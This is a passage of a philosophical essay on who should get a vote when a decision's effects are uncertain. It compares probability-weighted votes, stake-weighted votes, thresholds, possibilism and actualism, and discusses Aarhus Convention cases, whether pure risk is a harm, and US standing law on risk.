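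The council could instead sort effects into a few broad bands, each ten times as serious as the last. It would then need only rough judgments, for example that losing a home is hundreds of times worse than being disturbed by lorries. But even with rough judgments of seriousness, the council would no longer be using probability alone.

### Unequal votes and equal status

A more basic objection to both weightings is that giving people unequal votes treats them as unequal. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, point out that the value of a vote depends on how many votes other people have. If two people are dividing a cake and one has 51% of the votes, that person decides everything, and the other's 49% has no more effect than 1% would. Giving some people two votes and others one can also suggest that the others are lesser citizens. Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that even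 someone who wants everyone to have only *enough* of a say, not an equal one, has good reason to support equal votes.

The cake example is most convincing when the same person always has the 51%. In Angell and Huseby's example of three proposals, each person has the majority on one of them. As with the lottery, weights that follow exposure to a hazard need not rank anyone above anyone else. Prioritarian weights are more awkward, because they would publicly mark some people as badly off.

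Philosophers disagree about whether equal status requires equal votes. Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny think that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and they object that unequal votes would prevent this. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people with different numbers of votes can still relate as equals, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, discusses three philosophers who deny that equal moral standing justifies equal votes. Ronald Dworkin and David Estlund defend equal votes for other reasons, while Steven Wall thinks a scheme like Mill's is compatible with equal standing.

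In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) hold that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting, and so question why dual citizens may vote in two countries. Their solution is the fixed budget of voting power described earlier, which Angell and Huseby call the equal quantum. It is meant to keep people equal while letting them use more votes where they have more at stake.

Under this scheme, nobody has to measure anyone else's stakes. If the lane's residents spend all their votes on the lorries and the main street's residents spend a fiftieth of theirs, the lane wins by 50 to 20. But people with a lot at stake in many decisions do badly. If the lane's residents split their votes equally between the lorries, a flood scheme and a chemical plant, they would have fewer than 17 votes to spend on the lorries and would lose.

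Flanigan and colleagues analysed a similar scheme, in which voters divide a budget among several elections and each extra bit of weight on an election uses up more of the budget than the last. If voters are honest and think each extra bit of weight improves their chances equally, they do best by matching their weights to their stakes. The distortion in each election is then at most δm², where δ is the largest possible ratio between two voters' total stakes. Organisers can keep δ small by choosing a balanced set of issues, such as a question about public transport, which matters most to people without cars, and one about potholes.

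Angell and Huseby object that equal power over the world is the wrong goal. Suppose Albert votes in France, Brita votes in Sweden, and both fall in love with someone in Australia. Australian border rules now matter equally to both. But a French vote carries more power in the world than a Swedish one. Equalizing their power would therefore mean giving Albert a smaller vote in Australia than Brita, which seems unfair to him.

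In his later work, Goodin defends equal votes in electing representatives who decide many different questions, because people's stakes should roughly balance out across those questions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take a similar view of national elections. Goodin thinks the stakes may not balance out for a school board or a water board, where votes might have to be weighted by stakes.

Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal but asking each citizen, before voting, to consider everyone's claims and give more weight to those of the people most affected. This avoids both unequal votes and official estimates of anyone's stakes, but people with a lot to lose would depend on everyone else's goodwill. To keep the lorries off their lane, the 50 residents would need 476 people on the main street to vote for lorries outside their own homes.

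## Equal votes for everyone likely, or merely possible, to be affected

A body that keeps votes equal can use probability only to decide who gets a vote. Everyone it admits has the same vote, whether their chance of being affected is 90% or barely meets the threshold. Theorists disagree about where to set that threshold. Lagerspetz's version of the all-affected principle requires an effect to be likely, while Goodin thinks a mere possibility is enough. The philosopher Kim Angell rejects both tests, arguing that people are entitled to a vote only if a decision will actually affect them.

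### Likely and foreseeable effects

Lagerspetz requires an effect to be both likely and significant but gives no figure for either threshold. If "likely" has its everyday meaning of more likely than not, there may be nobody entitled to vote on a dangerous decision. Suppose a firm wants to store explosives beside a town. Its lorries will certainly make a little noise, and there is a 1% chance of an explosion that would destroy the town. Taken literally, the principle gives nobody in the town a vote, because the noise is insignificant and the explosion is unlikely.

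The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to one decision or to everything a government does. Suppose a council takes 40 unrelated decisions a year, and each has a 5% chance of significantly affecting a commuter from the next town. Any one decision is unlikely to affect the commuter, but the chance that at least one of the 40 will is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. So the commuter would have no vote in a referendum on any one of the decisions but could have a vote in the council election.

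Hultin Rosenberg's test defines the demos of a whole state rather than of a single decision. Membership depends on the foreseeable consequences of whatever the state has the authority and capacity to decide. Hultin Rosenberg considers this more plausible than either the standard principle, which bases membership on a state's policies, or the main alternative, which bases it on the possible consequences of all possible decisions.

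This definition doesn't depend on what the state decides. If a parliament has the power and the money to build a nuclear plant on the coast, the people it would foreseeably harm belong in the demos even if parliament votes against building it. A foreseeable effect also doesn't have to be likely. Engineers can foresee a reactor accident and plan for it while expecting it never to happen, so the definition could include the city across the strait, which a "more likely than not" test would leave out.

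The limit to legal authority is harder to justify, because people often have most to fear from a government when it exceeds its authority. Under this limit, a government that was able and willing to bomb its neighbours would not owe them a vote on account of that risk if the bombing would be illegal.

### The public concerned in environmental law

The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty adopted in Denmark in 1998, also uses the word "likely". It gives "the public concerned" the right to participate in decisions, but not to vote on them. Under article 2(5), as reproduced by the legal database LawPlayer, this includes anyone a decision affects or is likely to affect, and anyone with an interest in it. The authorities must notify these people early, while all options are still open, let them see the relevant information, accept their comments and take due account of what they say.

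In 2002 the treaty's member countries set up a Compliance Committee to review complaints. According to an EU document hosted by the Austrian Parliament, the committee's findings become binding interpretations of the treaty once the member countries endorse them. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the main findings, several of which concern who counts as "likely to be affected".

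In a Czech case, the committee called the definition "very broad" and said its reach depends on the nature and size of the project. A nuclear plant may affect more people than a tannery or a slaughterhouse, including people in neighbouring countries. In a second Czech case, about a nuclear plant, the committee held that people may belong to the public concerned even if the risk of an accident is very small. It considered how bad an accident would be, whether it could harm people within its possible range, and what those people feared.

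The committee applied the same approach to Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant in the west of England. In 2013 the German politician Sylvia Kotting-Uhl had complained that the United Kingdom gave Germans no chance to take part in the plant's environmental impact assessment. The committee replied that the treaty forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile, so the public concerned can include foreigners. It added that authorities must not rely only on the risk "in statistical terms" when deciding who is likely to be affected. The committee adopted its findings on 19 June 2017, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2017). It found that the United Kingdom had broken the treaty, but construction had already begun, and the Consultation Institute thought the ruling very unlikely to affect the project (*UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*).

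A later case shows how easily people in a neighbouring country can qualify as affected. In July 2020 Spain extended the life of the two reactors at Almaraz, less than 100 km from the Portuguese border, to 2027 and 2028. *ACCC/C/2020/183 (Spain)*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, reports that the public in both countries had no opportunity to take part. Spain argued that extending a permit did not require an environmental assessment and that its safety regulator's involvement meant there were no undue risks. The committee found against Spain and held that the Portuguese public was "undoubtedly" among those affected or likely to be affected.

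So although the treaty says "likely", the committee does not apply a fixed probability threshold. A small chance of a disaster is enough, so the test depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Bird watchers who want nests left intact can qualify regardless of probability, and environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law automatically count as having an interest. A rule this broad would be alarming if it gave people votes, but it is much less worrying when it gives them only information and a chance to comment.

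### Everyone who could possibly be affected

Goodin's 2007 article gives votes to "all interests possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda" (quoted in Angell 2019, *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*). Goodin reaches this position, possibilism, by widening the electorate step by step. The electorate first has to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, so that its membership doesn't depend on which option wins. But choosing the options is also a decision that affects people. A council that votes on two sites for a landfill has already decided not to consider a third, and the people near the third site had an interest in that choice. Including everyone whom any conceivable agenda might affect solves this problem, but it leaves out almost nobody.

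Lagerspetz gives an economic reason for the same result. Money or time spent on one purpose could always have been spent on another, so every decision to spend it is also a decision not to spend it on anything else. A village that repairs its church roof could have sent the money to a hospital on another continent, so the patients there have a possible interest in the village's decision.

Goodin accepts that in principle "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", a conclusion many people would take as proof that something has gone wrong. He also accepts that such an arrangement may be wildly impractical, in which case people should look for the closest feasible one.

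Goodin's later proposal is much more moderate. It would keep local and national governments and add a higher tier with limited powers, in which everyone affected by a cross-border matter would have one vote for representatives. Purely local matters would stay with local voters. But somebody would have to decide which matters are purely local, and under possibilism hardly any are. The tiers make sense only if a remote possibility of being affected counts for little.

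Lagerspetz doubts that "closest to the ideal" means anything here. If it's impractical for all of humanity to vote on a village's roof, it doesn't follow that the next best electorate is the next largest, the nation, because whatever makes a world vote impractical may make a national vote a bad idea too. If closeness has several aspects, the comparisons may even go in a circle, with one arrangement closer than a second, the second closer than a third, and the third closer than the first, each in a different respect. A utilitarian who can't find the best option can at least compare the available ones by a single measure, total utility. Possibilism has no such measure, so once practicality forces people to draw boundaries, it gives no way to decide where.

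### Whether extra voters do any harm

Goodin also has a reason not to worry about including too many people. If people vote only according to their interests, the million unaffected voters in Lagerspetz's case have no reason to prefer either side. About half will vote each way, their votes will cancel out, and the 1,000 affected voters will decide. On this argument, including people who have no interest in the decision does not change the result, though it is still a mistake to exclude anyone who has one.

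The argument works if the million stay at home, as Lagerspetz points out people with literally no interest would, but not if they vote at random. If a million people each toss a coin to decide their vote, the typical gap between the two sides is about 1,000 votes (the square root of a million). If the 1,000 affected people all vote the same way, the coin-tossers will outvote them about 16% of the time. If the affected people split 600 to 400, the coin-tossers will reverse their decision about 42% of the time.

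Real voters don't vote at random either. Lagerspetz observes that people often vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or preferences about how others should live. Even a slight common leaning can decide the result. If 501,000 of the million vote one way and 499,000 the other, the lead of 2,000 is enough to defeat the thousand, even if they vote unanimously. Many national decisions mainly affect a minority, such as an ethnic group, people with a particular disability or workers in one industry. A majority that disapproves of a sexual minority may have nothing at stake in the laws that govern that minority, but its votes won't cancel out.

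Lagerspetz adds that if extra voters were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without wronging anybody, provided it gave the new citizens equal votes. Demands for secession, autonomy or local government inside a democracy would also be pointless. The annexed people might go on getting their way for years, but only as long as the majority happened to agree with them or be indifferent. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that the right to exclude others may matter as much for self-government as the right to be included.

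Goodin's later chapter makes a weaker claim that survives these objections, that a reason to give some people a vote is not automatically a reason to deny it to others. That is true, so anyone who wants to keep people out has to show that letting them in does damage. Lagerspetz's cases show damage from large numbers of unaffected voters, but they don't show much damage from a few.

### An ideal and its approximation

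Angell defends actualism, the view that only actual effects entitle people to a vote, and counts only effects on a person's autonomy. On this account, people should take part in a polity's decisions if and only if the decisions will affect the central life plans they have freely chosen, or will prevent them from forming or changing such plans. If Norway closed its borders to travellers, most tourists would go somewhere else, so they have no claim to vote on the closure. But a German who divided life and work equally between Germany and the Lofoten islands could have a claim to vote in both countries.

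The electorate stays small mainly because it includes only people who are actually affected. Almost any decision could conceivably disrupt almost anyone's plans through a long enough chain of causes. Including everyone who might be affected would therefore make the electorate nearly global again, however strict the account of which interests count.

Even actual effects can spread a long way. Angell imagines Britain switching to driving on the right and subsidising new cars. The direct effect on life plans falls mainly on a few devoted owners of veteran cars, but the money for the subsidies has to come from other budgets, such as health or education. This resembles the example of the church roof, except that the people affected are only those who actually lose funding, not everyone who might have received it.

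Goodin objects that nobody can identify the affected before the vote. Angell cites a reply by Owen and adds that an actualist principle is meant as an ideal of democratic legitimacy against which people can judge real procedures, not as a procedure for drawing up an electoral roll. Those who draw up the roll have to predict whom a decision will affect, and they will sometimes be wrong, but their mistakes don't change who was entitled to vote. Goodin likewise treats possibilism as an ideal that real institutions can only approximate.

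On this view, a villager with a 20% chance of being affected has either a full claim to a vote or none, not a fifth of a claim. The 20% reflects uncertainty about which is true. Similarly, a court treats a defendant as guilty or innocent even when the evidence leaves doubt.

Angell also says that a decision is democratically illegitimate unless the correct demos makes it. This standard would be almost impossible to meet if it were all-or-nothing. If officials classify each of 1,000 people with 99% accuracy, and their errors are independent, the chance that they make no mistakes is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Actualism therefore needs a measure of how bad each mistake is, just as possibilism needed a measure of closeness.

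### The costs of two mistakes

An actualist who draws up the roll can make two mistakes. Let X be the cost of excluding someone whom the decision turns out to affect, and I the cost of including someone whom it doesn't. For a person whose probability of being affected is p:

- including the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × I;
- excluding the person is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × X.

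Including is better when (1 − p) × I is less than p × X, which rearranges to:

p > I / (I + X)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. Criminal courts face the same kind of choice. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

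In the earlier example of the river board, the probability of being flooded was 0.9 in the hamlet, 0.2 in the village and 0.001 in the town. The rule then gives these electorates:

| How bad wrong exclusion is | Threshold | Who gets a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inclusion costs nothing | 0 | Hamlet, village and town |
| 2,000 times as bad as wrong inclusion | 0.0005 | Hamlet, village and town |
| 9 times as bad | 0.1 | Hamlet and village |
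| Equally bad | 0.5 | Hamlet |
| One nineteenth as bad | 0.95 | Nobody |

The top row is Goodin's electorate. If extra voters do no harm, then I is zero and anyone with any chance of being affected should have a vote. An actualist could accept this conclusion without agreeing that a possible effect entitles anyone to anything. But the conclusion fails if extra voters do even slight harm. If wrongly including someone is even a thousandth as bad as wrongly excluding someone, the threshold rises to about 0.001, which excludes most of the world from most local decisions.

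If "likely" means more likely than not, limiting the vote to people likely to be affected makes sense only if wrongly excluding someone is as bad as wrongly including them. That assumption may be reasonable for a vote on the colour of the village hall, but it is much less reasonable when those excluded could have no say over a risk to their lives.

X can therefore differ from person to person. In the coastal nuclear plant example, the table sets the harm of wrongly including anyone at 5 and compares a fixed X of 10 with an X equal to each person's stake.

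| Person | Probability p | Threshold if X is 10 for everyone | Threshold if X equals the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour (stake 10) | 0.8 | 0.33: included | 0.33: included |
| Fisher (stake 50) | 0.4 | 0.33: included | 0.09: included |
| City resident (stake 15,000) | 0.0008 | 0.33: excluded | 0.0003: included |

When p is small, the second version comes close to including everyone whose expected stake, p × s, is greater than I. This is roughly how the Aarhus committee treats nuclear plants, where a very small risk can be enough to include someone because the harm would be large. Under a threshold on probability alone, leaving someone out counts as equally bad whatever they stand to lose.

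The harm done by wrongly including someone also depends on what they are included in. An unnecessary letter to a planning authority takes up a few minutes of an official's time, while an unnecessary vote can change the result. The same person can therefore be above the threshold for a right to comment but below the threshold for a vote.

One weakness of the formula is that it adds up mistakes one person at a time. Suppose the 700 people in the hamlet and village split 400 to 300 over the embankment. One indifferent voter from the town can't reverse that result, but if all 20,000 people in the town vote at random, they will reverse it about 24% of the time. The average harm per extra voter depends on how many others are added and whether they lean the same way. A board that assessed the town's residents individually might find each of them harmless and still lose control of the decision to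 them as a group. It would have to consider each group's size when setting the threshold, much as it would under probability weighting when many small probabilities add up to a majority.

### Choosing between thresholds and weights

The options so far give each person either a full vote or none. If fractional votes are possible, the best choice depends on how the harm from a mistake grows with its size.

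Suppose first that the cost grows in proportion, so that someone who deserved a full vote and got half of one suffers half the wrong of exclusion. If a person gets a fraction w of a vote, the expected cost is:

p × X × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × I × w

The expected loss is linear in w, so it is always lowest at either a full vote or none, and the threshold rule is right. If the two mistakes are equally bad and each counts as a loss of 1, excluding a villager whose p is 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.2. Giving the villager a fifth of a vote has a higher expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

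Now suppose that the cost grows with the *square* of the error, so that being half a vote short is only a quarter as bad as being a whole vote short. With equal costs, the expected cost becomes:

p × (1 − w)² + (1 − p) × w²

Setting the slope to zero gives −2p(1 − w) + 2(1 − p)w = 0, so w = p, which is probability weighting. The lowest possible cost is p × (1 − p), which the table compares with the costs of full votes and exclusion.

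| Probability p | Cost of a full vote | Cost of no vote | Cost of a fractional vote equal to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (hamlet) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 (village) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 (town) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |

Fractional votes help most when the probability of being affected is close to one half, and hardly help when it is near zero or one. For a town resident, the gain over having no vote is one millionth.

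The harm of losing some of one's say may grow faster than in proportion to the amount lost. Losing the last of one's say seems worse than losing a little of a full vote, since a person with no say can be ignored completely. But squaring is only one way to represent this, and it comes from statistics rather than democratic theory.

The objection that unequal votes insult people, however, counts against fractional votes, because the insult may begin as soon as someone's vote is smaller than a neighbour's. Suppose every fractional vote does an extra fixed harm of 0.09. A fraction is then worth giving only to people whose probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. The river board would give the hamlet full votes and the village and town none, exactly as it would with a threshold of one half. Someone who accepts the case for weights can therefore end up giving equal votes if most people's probabilities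 are high or low.

Weighting by exactly p also assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. With squared errors and unequal costs, the best fraction is:

w = pX / (pX + (1 − p)I)

If I is zero, everyone with any chance of being affected gets a full vote, which gives Goodin's electorate again. If wrong exclusion is nine times as bad as wrong inclusion, each villager should get about 0.69 of a vote instead of 0.2, and each town resident about 0.009 instead of 0.001. The village would then have 48% of the votes, the hamlet 27% and the town 25%, compared with 33%, 60% and 7% under plain probability weighting. Arrhenius's proposal therefore depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, just as a threshold does, though less visibly.

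### Arbitrary cut-offs

Angell raises a general objection to thresholds while discussing a rival principle, which gives a vote to everyone subject to a state's laws. That principle seems to give tourists a vote. One fix is to require that a person be subject to the laws for a minimum time, such as a year, but Angell sees no non-arbitrary way to choose the minimum and expects counterintuitive cases wherever it is set.

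Angell concedes that weights might avoid arbitrary cut-offs, but argues that they create other problems. Owen had suggested giving tourists a smaller vote by weighting votes partly by how long people will be subject to the laws. Angell replies that women would then generally get more votes than men, since they live longer on average. Probability weights could have similar results. If flood victims were more likely to be old, for example, old people would get larger votes on flood defences, though this would at least reflect a real difference in risk.

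The cost formula makes a probability threshold less arbitrary, because it bases a threshold of 0.1 on the judgment that wrong exclusion is nine times as bad as wrong inclusion. But the threshold is still imprecise, since few people could say whether wrong exclusion is nine times as bad or only four. Four would raise the threshold to 0.2 and put the village on the borderline.

The formula also implies that mistakes near the line do little harm. If X is 9 and I is 1, excluding someone with a probability of 0.099 has an expected loss of 0.891, while including them has an expected loss of 0.901. For someone at 0.101, the expected loss is 0.909 if excluded and 0.899 if included. Putting either person on the wrong side of the line therefore adds about 0.01 to the total. This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds waste information, but it doesn't satisfy the person at 0.099, who can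 still point out that a nearly identical neighbour has a full vote.

Most democracies already use a sharp line of this kind, the voting age. It causes less resentment than a probability threshold might, because nearly everyone reaches it eventually and nobody falls below it again. With a probability threshold, people would gain a vote on one decision and lose it on the next. Lagerspetz notes that established democracies almost never take votes away from large groups without violence, and that even voting ages are hardly ever raised. People who have had a vote seem to think losing it is much worse than never having had it. If they are right, X is larger for them, and the threshold for removing people from an existing electorate should be lower than the threshold for adding people from outside.

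A river board could respond by setting a separate threshold for each kind of say. Suppose it judges that wrongly ignoring someone is 2,000 times as bad as needlessly reading their comments, but that wrongly denying someone a vote is nine times as bad as wrongly giving one. The threshold would then be 0.0005 for commenting and 0.1 for voting. The town's residents, whose probability of being affected is 0.001, could read the flood maps and submit objections but not vote. Residents of the hamlet and village would have equal votes, which would give the village 500 of the 700. If the embankment protected the village's fields, the village could still approve the plan over the objections of everyone in the hamlet.

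## Whether exposure to a risk already counts as being affected

Barsebäck, the Swedish nuclear plant in Arrhenius's example, stood across the water from Copenhagen. Its two reactors started up in 1975 and 1977 and closed in 1999 and 2005, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*. Padovani (2022), in *Climate Round-Up*, reports that the Danish government campaigned for decades to have the plant closed. But the Danes could only lobby Sweden, because they had no vote on where the plant was built, how it was maintained or when it closed.

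Barsebäck never had a serious accident. Nobody was hurt in its best-known incident, in July 1992, when steam from a safety valve stripped insulation off nearby pipes and the debris partly clogged the filters of the emergency cooling system.

Ex ante, everyone in Copenhagen had some chance of being affected by an accident, but none happened, so ex post nobody was affected by one. The choice-situation reading counts people as affected if the options differ in value for them. This doesn't settle whether Copenhageners were affected, because it leaves open whether a worse prospect is already worse for a person. Suppose the alternative was a site in the far north of Sweden, where the plant would also have run safely. Judged by what would actually have happened, a Copenhagener would have fared about equally well either way and so had nothing at stake. But when parliament chose, the northern site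 clearly offered Copenhagen better prospects.

The plant did have some ordinary effects on Denmark. In *Ove Nathans tale ved protesttoget mod Barsebäck*, a speech at a protest march, the physicist Ove Nathan pointed to the money the Danish state had spent on an emergency plan. He also argued that the plant was already interfering in Denmark's affairs, in answer to people who had said that Denmark could not open talks about closing it because that would be meddling in a neighbour's.

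Costs and worries like these are real effects, but they are a poor guide to who should have a say. A country that made no emergency plan would be in more danger than Denmark, yet it would show fewer of these effects. A government could even shrink the demos by keeping a danger secret. If people exposed to a danger have a claim to a say whether or not they know about it, that claim has to come from the risk itself.

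### Arguments for counting risk as a harm

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because it leads to no injury and the victim doesn't know about it. Nearly everyone agrees that the woman does something seriously wrong, but they disagree about whether she also harms her housemate.

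The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein thinks that imposing an unwanted risk on someone already leaves them worse off, because people want not to be at risk and the risk sets back that legitimate interest. Bowen replies that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. Someone who wants snow in order to go skiing gains nothing from the snow if they never ski. In the same way, someone who wants to be free of a risk in order to stay unhurt loses nothing from the risk if they stay unhurt.

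Some people may want safety for its own sake, and the reply doesn't work for them. But then the same plant would harm people who mind being at risk and not their calmer neighbours, and that difference would be an odd basis for handing out votes. Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* still defends the desire-based view, while acknowledging that most of the literature denies that exposure to a risk is a harm.

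John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that exposure to risk harms people by reducing their autonomy. To run their own lives, people need enough acceptable options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it, and enough traps would leave a person nowhere safe to walk. By analogy, a dangerous plant takes away the option of living safely in the city nearby.

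This explains why a hidden danger can matter, but Bowen points out that it leaves out babies and people with advanced dementia, who have no autonomy to lose. Playing Russian roulette on a baby is no better than playing it on an adult. The case of the sleeping housemate is also difficult, because it is unclear which of her options the gun removes.

### When the harm would begin

Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that these accounts fail however they define risk. Suppose first that risk depends on what a reasonable person would believe. Beth points a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice, and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but that chamber holds a blank. Rowe argues that the one-in-six risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it can't interfere with Adam's interests.

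Suppose instead that risk is a fact about the world. Beth now has a gun that will shoot Adam if number 13 comes up in a lottery machine with twenty balls. Rowe asks when the risk begins to harm him. Adam is in no danger before the machine starts, and the lottery is over once a ball is out, so the harm would have to begin while the balls are spinning. But if a perfect predictor told a guardian looking after Adam's interests that number 13 would not come up, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian should be willing to pay something.

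Stefánsson replies in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that the example contains no risk. He takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as anyone possibly could. If a perfect prediction is possible, this reasoner would give number 13 a probability of zero, and Adam was never in danger. If no such prediction is possible, the guardian has a reason to pay. On this account, risk is like temperature in that the facts determine it and it can make a run unsafe for someone who knows nothing about it.

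This is a good answer to Rowe, but it makes risk nearly useless for deciding who gets a vote. If an ideal reasoner in 1975 could have known that Barsebäck would never have a serious accident, then Copenhagen was never at risk, but no actual person could have found that out at the time. Rowe similarly notes that people usually cannot know the objective risks they impose.

A government has to go by the available evidence, but the revolver case calls evidence-based risk into question. Evidence-based risk also changes when nothing in the plant does. The filters at Barsebäck clogged sooner than the safety analysis had assumed, so a reasonable engineer would have put the danger higher in August 1992 than in June, even though Danes had not become more exposed. Perry, who denies that imposing a risk is a harm, adds in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that facts alone can't settle how large a risk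 one person has imposed on another, because it depends on what the person imposing it ought to have known, which is partly a moral question.

### A claim without a harm

Rowe and Bowen both accept that imposing a risk can be wrong even if it harms nobody, so someone exposed to a risk could have a claim against it even if it doesn't make them worse off.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to risks of harm. On its own this right would rule out driving, so Hansson allows it to be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, as when drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to travel.

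Barsebäck fits this condition badly. Malmö was about 30 kilometres from the plant and Copenhagen only 20. People in Malmö bore a risk from a power station that served their own country, and they could vote for the parliament that oversaw it. People in Copenhagen bore at least a similar risk, but they had no such vote and a much weaker claim to the benefits. Hansson's test would also count the risks that Danish industry posed to Sweden and any Swedish electricity that Denmark used.

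Even if people have a right against exposure to risk, Hansson argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that building a plant should not require the consent of everyone near it. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment, but giving a similar veto to everyone affected by an engineering project would stop almost all projects. Planners also cannot identify the affected group precisely enough to ask everyone in it, which is the boundary problem again.

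This seems a better basis for a say than the claim that risk is a harm. It covers babies and people who are asleep, and it explains why people exposed to a risk are owed something even if they escape harm. But it doesn't determine how much of a say they should get. Everyone a decision exposes to any risk has the right, and the right can hardly carry the same weight for someone with a one-in-a-billion chance of injury as for someone with an even chance.

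### How a probability becomes a stake

Counting exposure to a risk as an effect can greatly raise a person's probability of being affected. In the earlier example of a coastal nuclear plant, the city resident's probability was 0.0008, an 80% chance that parliament would approve the plant multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. If exposure counts, the probability is 0.8, because approval alone would expose the resident to the risk.

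If the exposure itself counts as the effect, the resident is *certain* to be affected if parliament approves the plant, so the probability is 0.8. The 1 in 1,000 chance of the loss now helps determine how bad the effect is. None of the arguments above establishes how bad exposure is, but the obvious measure is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size, which is 0.001 × 15,000 = 15.

| Person | p and s if only the loss counts | Votes out of 100 by p | p and s if exposure counts | Votes out of 100 by p | Expected stake on both counts |
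|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.8 and 10 | 67 | 0.8 and 10 | 33 | 8 |
| Fisher | 0.4 and 50 | 33 | 0.8 and 25 | 33 | 20 |
| City resident | 0.0008 and 15,000 | under 0.1 | 0.8 and 15 | 33 | 12 |

If exposure to a risk counts as being affected, probability weighting raises the city resident's share of the vote from almost nothing to a third, although nothing about the plant has changed. Weighting by expected stake gives everyone the same votes whether or not exposure counts, because the chance of harm is included either in the probability of being affected or in the size of the stake.

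Probability weighting faces a serious problem because it needs a sharp distinction between how likely an effect is and how large it is, and anyone can redraw that distinction by redescribing the effect. Before we can use Arrhenius's rule to assign a vote to someone who lives beside a reactor, we have to decide whether the relevant effect is an accident or living beside the reactor.

Counting exposure also makes the demos much larger. In the earlier laboratory example, the eight billion outsiders had 8,000 votes in total. If exposure is an effect, running the laboratory is certain to affect all of them, so they get eight billion votes. The result is the same if only actual effects earn a vote, since all eight billion are actually exposed. Supporters of either view could count only significant exposure, but that sets a threshold on the size of the risk, which probability weighting was meant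 to avoid.

Treating exposure as a harm may also count the same thing twice. If exposure is one harm and the accident is a further harm, the resident's expected stake doubles from 12 to 24 and the fisher's from 20 to 40. The neighbour's stays at 8, because the noise is certain once the plant is approved, so the neighbour's share of the votes falls from 20% to 11%. Someone who weights votes by expected stake should therefore count either the exposure or the accident, not both, unless there is a separate reason to think being at risk is bad in its own right.

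### How American courts treat risk

US federal courts face a version of this question whenever someone sues over a danger that has not yet hurt them. To have standing, the right to bring the case, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave two different answers in one case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The agency had allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Council, an environmental group, sued on behalf of its members. Its expert predicted that this use would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

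In March 2006 the judges dismissed the case. They divided ten deaths among 293 million Americans over the 145 years covered by the expert's model, and got a risk of 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year. NRDC had argued that any increase in risk is an injury. The judges answered that a risk of 1 in 100 billion would still be trivial if it doubled. They also refused to count the extra precautions that members might take against the sun, because these would be irrational at such odds.

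In August the same D.C. Circuit judges withdrew the opinion and let NRDC sue. The EPA's own expert had told them that a lifetime risk made more sense than an annual one. The judges now considered the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer, which the pesticide industry estimated at 1 in 200,000 and the EPA at 1 in 129,000. They found this risk sufficient, although the court usually requires a "substantial probability" of injury. NRDC then lost the case because the treaty decisions it relied on were not enforceable law.

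The science had hardly changed between March and August. If 2,000 cancers are spread over 293 million people and 145 years, each person's risk is about 1 in 21 million per year. Over the full 145 years, it is about 1 in 146,500. Anyone who sets a probability threshold for voting would also have to choose a time period, and that choice could decide who gets a vote.

The size of the group also mattered. In theory, an association has standing only if at least one member could have sued alone, but the court found it easier to accept a tiny individual risk when it was multiplied across NRDC's nearly half a million members. The judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer. At the industry's figure, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one member would is about 91%. For a club of 100 people facing the same individual risk, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

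The D.C. Circuit soon became stricter. In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure monitors, it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court then seemed to demand something close to certainty. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their international communications. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that these plaintiffs had no standing. They had already spent money to keep their conversations private, but the Court held that people "cannot manufacture standing" in this way, according to the opinion on Casemine. Under this rule, the cost of Denmark's emergency plan would count only if the danger from Barsebäck was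 itself great enough.

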